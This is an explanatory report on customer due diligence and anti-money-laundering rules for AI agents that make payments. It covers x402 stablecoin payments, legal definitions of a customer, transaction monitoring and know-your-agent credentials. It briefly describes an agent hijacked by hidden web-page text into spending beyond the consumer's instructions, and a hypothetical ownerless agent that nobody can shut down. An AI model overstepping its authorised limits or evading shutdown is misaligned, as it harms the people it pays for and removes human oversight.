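# Customer due diligence rules for autonomous AI agents that hold and move money

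## How AI agents hold money and how anti-money-laundering rules work

Customer due diligence (CDD) is the checks that anti-money-laundering law requires banks, crypto exchanges and similar firms to make on their customers. The firm must identify the customer and the beneficial owner, meaning the human who ultimately owns or controls the customer or for whom a transaction is made. It must verify both identities against independent evidence, learn what the customer wants the account for, and monitor the account while it is open. "Know your customer" (KYC) is the common name for the identity checks. Governments require CDD because criminals find it harder to spend money linked to a real name, and because investigators can then trace a suspicious payment to a person.

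An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions. AI agents now buy goods, data and computing time using payment cards, accounts at crypto firms and crypto wallets. An AI agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. Legislators wrote the anti-money-laundering rules assuming that a person or company is behind every payment, and that some firm handling the payment can ask who it is. Whether the second assumption holds for an AI agent depends mainly on who controls the card credential or cryptographic key that releases the money.

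### The chain from standard to punishment

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, sets the global anti-money-laundering standards. It cannot fine a bank or convict anybody, but it has each country assessed in turn and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat business with a listed country as risky, which gives its government a reason to comply. Legislatures turn the standards into binding law, such as the Bank Secrecy Act in the United States. These laws cover specified kinds of firm, called obliged entities in European law, which must carry out the checks. Supervisors examine these firms and can fine them or withdraw their licences, and prosecutors can charge a firm or its managers when a failure to comply is a crime.

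An obliged entity that suspects a customer's money comes from crime must file a suspicious-activity report, a confidential notice to a national authority that collects such reports for investigators. The entity generally may not tell the customer about the report. The state checks very few payers itself; it requires firms to check them and punishes firms that don't. A payment that passes through no obliged entity goes unchecked, even if the payment is itself a crime.

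Crypto assets are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep synchronized. Each balance on it is held at an address, and anyone who knows the address's private key, a long secret number, can sign a transfer out of it. In a hosted wallet, a firm keeps the keys for the user. In an unhosted wallet, the user keeps them, and no regulated firm has to approve a transfer. A stablecoin is a crypto token whose issuer aims to keep its value fixed, usually at one US dollar. A virtual asset service provider (VASP) is FATF's term for anyone who exchanges, transfers or safeguards crypto assets for others as a business. FATF's standards give VASPs duties much like a bank's, including the travel rule, which requires firms in a payment chain to obtain, hold and pass on information about the payer and payee.

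FATF (2026) reported in July that 83% of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed travel-rule legislation, up from 73% a year earlier, but many do not yet supervise or enforce it effectively. Authorities also still have trouble identifying who is running a VASP business. FATF found that most of the illicit activity that investigators identify on blockchains now involves stablecoins. AI agents that pay in crypto also use stablecoins, but this is weak evidence that the agents are involved in illicit activity. The AI misuse that FATF describes involves people using AI to deceive others through deepfakes, synthetic identities and recruitment scams.

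### Three ways for software to pay

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of autonomous financial agents, defines such an agent by four features. It keeps financial assets or payment instruments over time, plans and executes transactions itself, does not need human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks, exchanges or other agents. A shopping tool that waits for a human to press "confirm" falls outside the definition. The paper uses "digital wallet" broadly to cover a delegated card credential, an account where a firm has custody, and a blockchain wallet, although these are very different for due diligence.

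An AI agent that pays by card never holds money of its own. The consumer enrols a card, and the card network issues a token, a substitute number that the network can tie to a particular use and to spending limits. The agent picks the goods and submits the token at checkout. The network translates the token back into the card number, the bank that issued the card approves or refuses the charge, and the purchase appears on the consumer's statement. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes Mastercard's push for shopping agents to use tokens of the card the consumer has already chosen, which preserves the consumer's rewards. Using that card also preserves the link to a bank that checked the consumer's identity when it opened the account.

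In the second arrangement, a firm keeps the private key and the AI agent has a login. The AI agent asks for a transfer, and the firm's software checks the request against limits the principal has set, then signs or refuses. *x402 getting started*, from Fireblocks, which sells crypto custody to institutions, documents one such product. The AI agent signs payments through Fireblocks, and the company that deploys it can cap what its agents spend. The simplest version is an account at a crypto exchange. The exchange holds the coins in its own wallets, records the customer's balance in its books, and gives the customer a software key that can place orders and that the customer can hand to an AI agent.

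The third way does not require a firm to open an account. A program can generate a private key and the matching address in a fraction of a second, and the address can receive money immediately. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone can create accounts and transfer funds "without registration or identification", and lists this among the features of cryptocurrency that bear directly on AI. For example, Mao and colleagues report that in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents, the language model either controls private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign.

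Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, contrasts conventional finance with decentralised finance (DeFi), meaning financial services that run as programs on a blockchain. In conventional finance, someone must open an account, pass identity screening and settle who is liable before software can act as a counterparty. In DeFi, an address that software controls can transact immediately. Gong still treats the legal principal as always human or institutional. That may well be the right legal answer for delegated action, but an investigator would still need to find out which person or institution is the principal.

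### One payment from request to settlement

The most widely used protocol for payments between machines is x402. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a status code that web engineers reserved in 1997 but websites hardly used. Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, introduced the protocol in May 2025 and later gave it to a foundation under the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that the x402 foundation had begun work with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

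Suppose a developer runs an AI agent that needs live web data, and a seller charges a tenth of a cent per request. The developer first puts some USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle, into the AI agent's wallet. From then on, as Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, explains, the software pays as it works and asks nobody to approve each purchase. Coinbase's *How x402 works* gives the sequence:

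1. The AI agent requests the data, as a browser requests a page.
2. The seller's server replies that it requires payment and quotes the price, the address to pay and the payment options it accepts.
3. The AI agent picks an option and signs an authorisation with its private key: in effect, "move 0.001 USDC from this address to that one". It repeats the request with the authorisation attached. No money has moved yet.
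4. The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator verifies it and reports back.
5. The server does the work.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network's fee, known as gas, and the USDC moves.
7. The facilitator confirms settlement, and the server releases the data.

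Settlement takes about a second, according to Coinbase's *FAQ*, and nobody can reverse it. A buyer who wants a refund depends on the seller to send a new payment. Anyone may run a facilitator, but a facilitator cannot divert the money, because an altered authorisation would fail the signature check.

None of these seven steps requires anyone to learn a name. The buyer doesn't fill out a signup form, and Coinbase tells sellers that their servers "do not need to manage client identities". Coinbase's facilitator "screens and settles payments", but screening usually means comparing an address with lists of addresses that investigators have tied to sanctions or crime, and finding no match does not identify the person behind the address. The developer may well have bought the USDC at an exchange that did check identity. In that case, that exchange has a name on file, but it is one or more transfers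 removed from the payment. The protocol also works if the USDC came from another unhosted wallet.

Agents' payments are also harder to monitor by ordinary means because they are small and frequent. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that they fall below nearly every value threshold and above nearly every count threshold. A bank that looks for unusually large transfers will miss them, while one that looks for unusually frequent transfers will flag all of them. Many existing controls also apply when a person confirms a payment, a step these payments lack.

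### How much AI agents actually pay

There is little public data on card payments made by AI agents. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year and has nearly 50 live AI partners, but *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many of those transactions came from AI agents. Visa's chief executive called the agentic business "very small". Research that Mastercard cited in July 2026 put "agent-mediated" purchases at 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. Even these shares may overstate the payments that software makes by itself. In September, Visa's chief executive said that consumers were using AI to shop but were not yet letting it control payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

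Payments through x402 leave a public record, so outsiders can count them. The main count comes from Chainalysis, another blockchain-tracing firm, which found more than 138 million payments by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase incubated. Over 87% of them were for less than ten cents. The count seems sound, but some of the payments may not be real purchases. Creating a wallet is free and the facilitator pays the gas, so anyone can send the same few dollars back and forth a million times.

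Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, tried to measure how much of this goes on. They collected every x402 payment they could identify on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, a total of 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. The usual signs of fake trading, high frequency and identical amounts, were of little use because genuine AI agents also pay at machine speed and at fixed prices. Instead, they checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own circle by tracing where wallets got their funds, grouping wallets that shared an unusual funder or a telltale address pattern, and following what the recipients did with the money.

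By this test, 21% of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a completely closed loop. Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves in a November 2025 campaign, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. Another 64% of the payments stayed within groups of linked wallets. In the largest group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of what it received back to the wallet that had funded the 337. Gas fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583.

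The remaining 15% of payments reached someone outside any identified group. The 64% may include legitimate activity, because a company that holds wallets for many customers' AI agents and funds them all from one treasury produces the same pattern as someone faking payments. The paper therefore gives a range for genuinely independent activity. The lower figure is $187,861, the amount that demonstrably went from outside payers to services in Coinbase's public catalogue. The upper figure is $20.3 million, the amount that could not be proved fictitious, and even that is less than half the headline value.

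Hodge used cruder filters on a wider dataset, covering $52.7 million across 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers cut the value to $25.6 million. Hodge then estimated how much of the remainder came from AI agents, which Ling and colleagues mostly do not address. This is hard to determine because an ordinary script can also use x402 and leaves the same record. A permissive test, which looked for small and varying amounts, attributed 7.5% to agents, or about $1.9 million over some sixteen months. A strict test, which also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller, attributed 0.6%, or about $154,000 over the same period. Hodge puts current agent volume at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, but concedes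 that this could be too low because an AI agent that repeatedly buys one service at a fixed price looks like a script under both tests.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which Visa paid for and wrote with the data firm Artemis, gives a third estimate of $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions up to April 2026, after removing wash trades and tests. Visa's summary gives the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals work out at about 14 cents. The three estimates cover different periods and blockchains and use different filters, so they should not match exactly, but all of them put real x402 commerce at no more than the low tens of millions of dollars. Hodge's unfiltered count of 198.9 million payments is roughly the number Visa ordinarily processes in six hours.

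Sums like these are too small to matter much to money launderers today. The more lasting problem is that the ledger doesn't show whether a payer is an AI agent, a script or a person. A duty that applied only to payments by AI agents would therefore need a trigger other than the payment record.

### Four cases

Four cases span the ways in which an AI agent holds money now or might later.

The *card agent* shops for a named consumer. For example, someone asks an assistant for running shoes under $120, and the assistant buys them with a token that stands in for that person's card number. A bank has verified the consumer and can block the token. Card agents exist as commercial products, on the small scale that Visa describes.

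The *custodial agent* trades for a company from an account at a crypto exchange. The exchange carried out due diligence on the company when the account was opened, and the company then gave its AI agent a software key that can place orders. This arrangement is also in use, and exchanges issued such keys to conventional trading programs long before language models could use them. The scale of trading by custodial agents is hard to establish because most of the trades are recorded in the exchange's own books, so outsiders cannot count them the way Ling and colleagues counted x402 payments.

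The *self-keyed agent* pays from an unhosted wallet, and its operator is unknown. An example is OpenClaw running on a rented server, with the private key on the same machine and a balance that came from another unhosted wallet. Its principal can switch it off and take the money, but no firm has ever asked for that person's name. Owners can claim an AI agent's address in some registries, but Hodge finds that registration is voluntary, nobody verifies the claims and most participants don't register. All the components of this case are in use today, but it is unclear how many such agents there are. Ling and colleagues found 491,587 paying addresses on Base, but when they grouped the addresses by operator, three operators accounted for more than half of all payments.

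An *ownerless agent* earns or trades to cover its expenses, including hosting, and has no principal and no one able to switch it off. An agent can have one of those last two properties without the other. A developer might abandon a program that the hosting company could still shut down, or might deliberately build one that nobody can stop while continuing to collect its profits. The law has no one to identify and nothing to seize only when both properties are present. AI agents can already hold keys and buy computing time, and sealed processors can hide a program's secrets from outsiders, although whoever owns the machine can still unplug it. A complete ownerless agent remains hypothetical. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with crypto, and say research is needed to establish which of these threats are realistic. Mao and colleagues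 distinguish four levels of autonomy, and even the highest assumes that humans still set the goals and constraints.

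## Who counts as the customer when software makes the payment

Anti-money-laundering law requires checks on customers, so a bank or crypto exchange dealing with an AI agent has to decide who the customer is. Under the main legal texts, the customer is the person or organisation using the agent, and the agent itself cannot be the customer. This rule identifies a customer for the card agent and the custodial agent, because their principals have accounts, but not for the self-keyed agent or the ownerless agent.

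### The legal definition of a customer

FATF's Recommendation 10 sets the global standard for customer due diligence. It bars financial institutions from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts in obviously fictitious names. They must carry out due diligence when they begin a business relationship, handle a large one-off transaction (from 15,000 dollars or euros, or 1,000 for virtual asset service providers), suspect money laundering or terrorist financing, or doubt the identity information they already hold.

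FATF's Recommendation 10 does not define "customer". The closest text is the glossary's definition of legal persons as entities other than human beings that "can establish a permanent customer relationship with a financial institution" or otherwise own property. Using this definition to decide whether software could qualify is circular, because the ability to become a customer is one of the criteria for being a legal person. Each country has to decide under its own law what counts as a person, and FATF's standard then applies on that basis.

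The US rule is more explicit. Banks have had to run a customer identification program since 2003, and the rule defines a customer as "a person that opens a new account". Treasury regulations define "person" to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". Before opening the account, the bank must obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. Treasury and the bank regulators proposed nearly the same definition for stablecoin issuers in June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

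Under both versions, if an individual opens an account for a child, or for a body that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, that individual is the customer. The same provision would most naturally apply to a developer who opened a bank account "for" an AI agent. The bank would take the developer's name and date of birth, and would not treat the agent as a customer.

The identification rule does not cover every US firm that holds money for others. According to the Federal Register notice, money transmitters, which can include crypto exchanges, do not have to run an identification program, although they must verify an individual's identity for certain activity. Exchanges generally check customers at sign-up anyway, as part of their wider anti-money-laundering programs.

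The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, lists the details firms must collect for each type of customer: individuals, legal entities, trustees, and other organisations that have legal capacity under national law. Software fits none of these types. But the EU's "business relationship" is a broader concept than the American "account". It needs no written contract and can arise from repeated dealings. Crypto firms must also identify the customer in one-off transactions below €1,000. An EU crypto firm that kept serving the same unhosted wallet might therefore have to carry out identity checks even if no one had opened an account.

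### Software that acts for a customer

A company has to rely on people to log in and sign on its behalf. The interpretive note to Recommendation 10 requires firms to verify that anyone claiming to act for a customer is authorized to do so, and to identify that person and verify their identity. The EU regulation imposes the same duty. The duty is weaker for American banks, which need information about the people who control a company's account only when they cannot otherwise verify the company itself.

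When the company's treasurer trades by hand, this duty requires an exchange that follows the FATF standard to check the treasurer's passport and authority. If the treasurer instead gives a software key to a custodial AI agent, the agent can make the same trades. Read literally, the duty covers a *person* purporting to act, and the agent is not a person, so the exchange has nothing further to check and the trading no longer requires an identified human.

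The AI agent is better treated as an instrument, with the treasurer who issued the key still acting for the company. The exchange can then meet its due diligence duty if it knows who issued the key and whether the company allowed that person to delegate trading to software. If the agent were treated as the company's representative, the exchange would have to verify an identity that no government has issued, for software that may be running in thousands of identical copies.

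An outside firm that runs the AI agent arguably purports to act for the customer, in which case the exchange should check the firm's authority too. The firm may also need a licence. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, lists payment services among the activities for which a technology company offering AI agents may need authorisation.

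US law on electronic transactions has treated software as a tool for a quarter of a century. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. The official commentary describes the program as a tool of the person who uses it, and that person as generally responsible for the results. The commentary also anticipates programs that learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and leaves courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

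The word "agent" is misleading here because, in the common law, an agent is a person who can owe duties to a principal and can sometimes be sued for exceeding their authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, treats programs as tools of their users and denies that they can be agents. If an AI agent overspends, it has no legal liability, so neither the bank nor the customer can recover the loss from it.

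The electronic-agent provisions are of limited help with due diligence. They prevent a known party from escaping a contract by blaming the computer. The federal E-Sign Act, passed in 2000, protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, so someone must first identify that person. A self-keyed agent's signature shows only that the signer controlled the private key. The model law also excludes most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including its rules on wire transfers between businesses. Under those rules, a payment order generally binds the customer if the bank accepted it in good faith using a commercially reasonable security procedure. A valid login may be enough to meet that requirement, even when an AI agent uses it.

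### Does a person always answer?

Gong's view that the legal principal is always human or institutional suggests that the existing rules already cover AI agents. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. Only a person, meaning an individual or an organisation that the law recognises, can be a customer.
2. Software is not a person.
3. Software can pay only from an account, and a person opens every account.
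4. So a person answers for every payment that software makes.

As written, the rules allow only persons to be customers. The customer is the consumer in the case of the card agent and the company in the case of the custodial agent. For the self-keyed and ownerless agents, the rules exclude the software but don't identify anyone else as the customer. Who counts as a person also depends on national law. If a legislature gave software legal personality, it would qualify as a customer under the American phrase "cognizable as legal personalities", without any change to the banking rules.

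AI agents are unlikely to gain legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission did not take up the idea. Idaho and Utah have since passed statutes against legal personhood for AI. An AI agent can operate through a company that has legal personality, but the rules on beneficial ownership then require identifying who owns the company. The software is therefore not a person in any of the four cases. For the ownerless agent, this also makes it unclear who, if anyone, owns the money in its wallet.

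A firm can trace a payment by the card agent or the custodial agent to a customer file. The argument fails for the self-keyed agent and the ownerless agent because they pay from unhosted wallets, so nobody has to open an account.

The June proposal in the Federal Register defines an account as a "formal relationship" between a stablecoin issuer and its customer. Owning or controlling the issuer's coins doesn't by itself create that relationship. Neither does a transfer in which the issuer takes part only through a smart contract, the program on the blockchain that records who holds the coins. The regulators considered an alternative in which every transfer could make someone a customer. They concluded that issuers would then have a worldwide duty to collect and verify the identities of individual users, which would be "nearly impossible" to carry out. They asked for comments on this assessment.

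A self-keyed agent can therefore receive and spend dollar stablecoins indefinitely without its operator becoming the issuer's customer. The operator would probably become a customer by redeeming coins directly with the issuer for dollars. The proposal would then require the operator's name, date of birth or formation, identification number and physical address, which could not be a post office box or virtual office. An operator who sells the coins through an exchange would have to go through that exchange's checks. An operator who only spends them on data and computing time may never go through either set of checks.

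The coins have often entered circulation through a firm that checked its customer, but that firm's file identifies only the original buyer. The file doesn't make that buyer responsible for later payments, just as a bank's record of a cash withdrawal doesn't make the customer responsible for everything later bought with the banknotes.

The conclusion that a person always answers probably holds for liability in three of the four cases. These include the self-keyed agent, because a court could hold its principal responsible if anyone found them. But the purpose of customer due diligence is identification, and for that the conclusion holds in only two cases.

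### What a verified name leaves out

Even for the card agent, a bank can know who its customer is without knowing who chose a payment. Suppose the consumer asked for running shoes under $120 and the statement shows $300 of electronics. The consumer may have changed their mind and asked for the electronics, the AI agent may have misread the instruction, or someone may have hijacked the agent, for example by hiding text on a web page that the model treated as a command. The customer's identity is the same in all three cases, so the bank cannot use it to tell them apart. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), an account of a banking conference in November, describes how the bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

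Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed AI agents in a speech in Milan on 16 November, which the Fed published as *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), Barr said that major banks report software agents trying to act inside retail customers' accounts, and that the banks cannot verify every agent's identity, the customer's permission, or whether the agent is following the customer's instructions. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026) describes the attempted actions as unauthorised. That is a stronger claim, because if a bank cannot verify permission, some of the agents may well be doing what the customer asked. Barr gave no count of the accounts affected, so it is hard to say how common this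 is.

The gap matters for money laundering as well as for refunds. Due diligence includes learning the purpose of the relationship, and when a payment looks odd, a compliance officer may ask the customer what it was for. A company whose AI agent picks its own suppliers may truthfully answer that it doesn't know why the agent paid a particular address, but a dishonest company can give the same answer. The officer can still report the payment as suspicious, but has lost one of the easier ways to tell an innocent customer from a guilty one.

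Software keys create a further problem for the custodial agent because the company can copy, lend or lose the key. An exchange that receives a correctly signed order learns only that the sender had the key. People have long rented out bank accounts to launderers, and banks look for signs of this, such as a new device or a login from another country, but an AI agent on a rented server can show the same signs in legitimate use.

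According to 金融界, Barr's proposed safeguards include explicit verification of consent for specific operations and technical limits on what agents can do. Strictly applied, the consent requirement would establish who chose a payment, because the customer would confirm it. It would also remove most of the point of an autonomous agent, which by Mao and colleagues' definition does not need approval for each transaction. Limits agreed in advance are a likelier compromise. A bank that knows the customer authorised shoes under $120 can refuse the $300 electronics without asking the customer. To do this, the bank needs a reliable record of the authorisation, which an ordinary card payment doesn't carry.

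### Monitoring software with rules made for people

Recommendation 10 also requires firms to check that transactions fit what they know about the customer and their business and level of risk. For a retail account, much of this knowledge concerns human habits, such as sleeping, shopping in familiar places and taking time to fill in a form. Rapid payments have been a useful warning sign because people using their own cards rarely make forty payments in a minute.

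The law firm Freshfields (2026) points out that many fraud systems raise an alert when payment requests arrive in quick succession, since this is typical of a compromised account, and that AI agents can legitimately produce the same pattern in seconds. Because hijacked accounts are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a bank has 10,000 accounts, one of which a thief controls, and its speed rule flags that account along with ten innocent ones, so one alert in 11 is real. If 200 other customers then start using AI agents that buy in bursts, the rule flags them as well, and one alert in 211 is real. The rule still catches the thief, but investigators may stop taking its alerts seriously, or the bank may raise the threshold until the thief gets through.

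Laundering rules have the same weakness. One classic sign is money that leaves an account almost as soon as it arrives, because launderers pass funds through a series of accounts to hide where the money came from. Barr's main worry about AI agents was that they might watch interest rates and move deposits between banks at high speed, which could turn a loss of confidence into a bank run within minutes. Agents that did this in calm markets, to earn their owners a slightly better rate, would also produce this pattern of quick transfers in many ordinary accounts.

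Banks could respond by monitoring each AI agent against its own normal behaviour. Freshfields recommends fraud analytics that can recognise an authenticated agent acting within its delegated authority. In some respects, monitoring agents should work better than monitoring people. A purchasing agent with a fixed task may behave more regularly than its owner, and a payment outside its agreed limits is a clear warning sign that banks can detect without statistics.

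But this mostly detects theft and malfunction. A launderer who opens an account and deploys an agent also sets its limits, so every payment will fall within them. The agent could keep amounts ordinary, vary its timing and spread purchases over many shops, all of which criminals now pay people to do. To catch a dishonest customer, the bank still needs to judge whether the activity makes sense for someone in that business with that income. For the self-keyed agent, there may be no firm with a customer profile to compare the payments against.

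To monitor AI agents separately, a bank must also know which payments come from them. An agent that logs in with the customer's own password can look like the customer. Two industry leaders told an American Banker conference in June that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). European and British rules on strong customer authentication, which typically require two independent proofs such as a password and a phone, have the same limitation. Freshfields finds that none of the current rules explicitly address authentication initiated by a non-human, and suggests that firms may need to ask regulators for guidance.

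### What authorities have said about AI agents

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have issued a customer due diligence rule specific to AI agents. FATF's horizon scan on AI and deepfakes and its July 2026 update on crypto assets both focus mainly on criminal uses of AI. Deepfakes that make false customers look genuine are already a problem, but custodial agents raise a different one, because the customer is genuine and the doubt is about who is giving the orders.

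The House Financial Services Committee discussed the subject at a hearing on 2 September. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that Heath Tarbert of Circle said AI agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. Circle issues USDC, so it stands to gain if Congress agrees. Lawmakers pressed the company on the identity controls needed when software initiates a transaction. PYMNTS's *Fed’s Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026) reports that Christopher Waller, another Federal Reserve governor, made that argument at the end of the month. Banks already have to prove that the person trying to pay is allowed to, and AI adds another layer to that task.

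Other officials' concerns overlap with Barr's. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) describes comments on 16 November by financial officials on opposite sides of the world. The officials wanted institutions to remain accountable for the agents they deploy and to be able to tell whether customers' agents have authority to move money. If AI agents were persons, the duty to check a customer's representatives would cover the question of authority. None of these remarks changed a bank's legal obligations.

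Britain has gone furthest. According to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*, the FCA and the Treasury are considering whether payment rules need to change for payments by AI agents. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that in October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising a report on agentic finance, notes that the UK does not currently define agent identity. The report calls for firms to know who authorised an AI agent and what authority it has, and envisages the agent having its own verifiable identity.

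The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms, in late November. According to Albu, firms should prepare for customers who use AI agents by deciding how they will recognise an agent, check that the customer has consented to its use, and find out the limits of its authority. This treats the human as the customer and the agent as the customer's means of access, as the due diligence texts do. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether it is appropriate to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they might take on by doing so.

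Because it mentions wallets, the guidance comes closer than any of the American remarks to addressing an agent that holds its own keys. It does not specify what a firm must find out about the person behind such a wallet, or what evidence would be enough, but a firm in doubt can comply by refusing the payment.

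## Credentials that tie an AI agent to a verified person

A bank's customer file shows who holds an account, but not whether the customer lets an AI agent use it or how much the agent may spend. "Know your agent" (KYA) is the industry's name for checks that tie an AI agent to a verified principal and to stated limits on what it may do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls KYA the equivalent of customer due diligence for agents. The aims are similar, but the law requires banks to carry out customer due diligence, while the KYA schemes now in use are voluntary. Card networks and technology companies designed most of these schemes.

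KYA is easy to confuse with KYC, authentication and reputation scores. KYC establishes who the customer is. Authentication establishes that whoever signs today holds the same password or key as last time, and an AI agent can pass it for years without anyone learning its owner's name. A reputation score sums up how earlier counterparties rated an agent. A highly rated agent may still have an unknown owner, and *AgentValve* (2026) points out that the score doesn't limit how much money a buyer risks by trusting it.

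Gong divides KYA into five checks. Identity covers who operates the agent and which legal person ultimately stands behind it. Capability is what the agent's model and tools enable it to do. Authority is what its principal permits, including which accounts or keys it may use and how much it may spend. Provenance is the evidence linking a payment to an instruction, a model version and the data the agent relied on. Recourse covers who can pause the agent, cancel its authority or dispute what it did. Gong also wants firms to keep monitoring agents after approving them, because their tools, models and counterparties change.

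An AI agent may be able to do much more than it is authorized to do. For example, a company may intend its custodial agent only to trade, but give it a software key that can also withdraw coins. An exchange that knows only what the key can do will allow a withdrawal.

A provenance record would help a compliance officer who asks a company why its agent paid an unusual address. But the company's own systems would usually produce that record, so it is better evidence when an honest customer's agent went wrong than when the customer is laundering money.

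### From a verified person to a signed payment

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and later contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2's *Agent Authorization* and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* set out how a person's approval can travel with a payment. For the consumer who wants running shoes under $120, it could work like this:

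1. A bank that has already verified the consumer issues a digital credential to the consumer's phone. AP2 leaves the details of this step to other standards.
2. The AI agent drafts a mandate, a machine-readable permission. It lists the acceptable shoes and shops, the $120 ceiling and an expiry time. It also includes the agent's public key, so that an agent without the matching private key cannot use it.
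3. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that ordinary code controls and no language model can alter, shows the consumer these terms. The consumer approves them, and the phone signs the mandate.
4. The agent finds a pair for $115. The shop sends a signed statement of the order, and the agent uses its own key to sign a final mandate for that order alone.
5. The shop checks the signatures and whether the goods fit the consumer's terms. The firm that supplies the card token checks the amount and the payee, as does the card network where one is involved. Ordinary code runs these checks, and if it meets a limit that it doesn't recognise, it must reject the mandate.
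6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts. Together with the mandates, these form a record of what the consumer approved, which the parties can produce in a dispute.

A bank would need this record to refuse the $300 of electronics, or to show afterwards that the consumer had approved only shoes. The shop does not have to learn the consumer's name. In AP2's worked example, it sees the last four digits of the card, the card network and a credential number. An investigator could take the credential number to the issuer, which has the consumer's name on file.

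AP2 limits the harm from an unwanted mandate mainly by making it short-lived. It recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and one sample mandate lasts an hour. An hour is long enough to buy a pair of shoes, but a company may want an agent to manage its cash for months, so somebody has to be able to cancel the mandate. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes delegation credentials that expire and can also be revoked early.

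Revocation works only if payees check for it, and a payee that relies on an outdated list may accept a mandate that its owner has already cancelled. *Internet-Draft AAP* (2026), a proposed internet standard, would make cancellations reach every participating organisation within a fixed time. Even then, revocation only prevents future payments, and x402 payments already made cannot be reversed.

### What three standards prove

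Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops tell approved shopping agents from other bots. *Securing agentic commerce*, written by Lohe and Allen for Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, describes the mechanism. The agent registers with Visa, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. The agent then signs its requests to shops. Cloudflare, acting for the shop, looks up the key and checks the signature and its expiry time. It also checks a one-time number, which stops anyone from reusing an old request, and a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Mastercard's Agent Pay works in much the same way, with its own directory.

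A valid signature proves that the agent is "Visa-approved", as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* puts it, but not who the shopper is. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the agent can pass on the shopper's email address, phone number or loyalty number if the shopper consents. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* says this information shows whether the shopper already has an account with the shop. Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration* adds that the agent signs these details with the same key as the request, so the shop is relying on the agent for their accuracy. Only the card links the purchase to the shopper's legal identity, which the issuing bank checked.

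AP2 can get closer to a legal identity, depending on who vouches for the consumer. If a bank issued the credential on the consumer's phone, the bank has a verified name for them. But AP2 also lets the AI agent's provider vouch, with its own signing key, that the consumer consented. No credential has to be issued in advance, and the provider may know the consumer only by an email address. Both routes produce a valid mandate, so a payee worried about money laundering would need to know which route produced the one it received.

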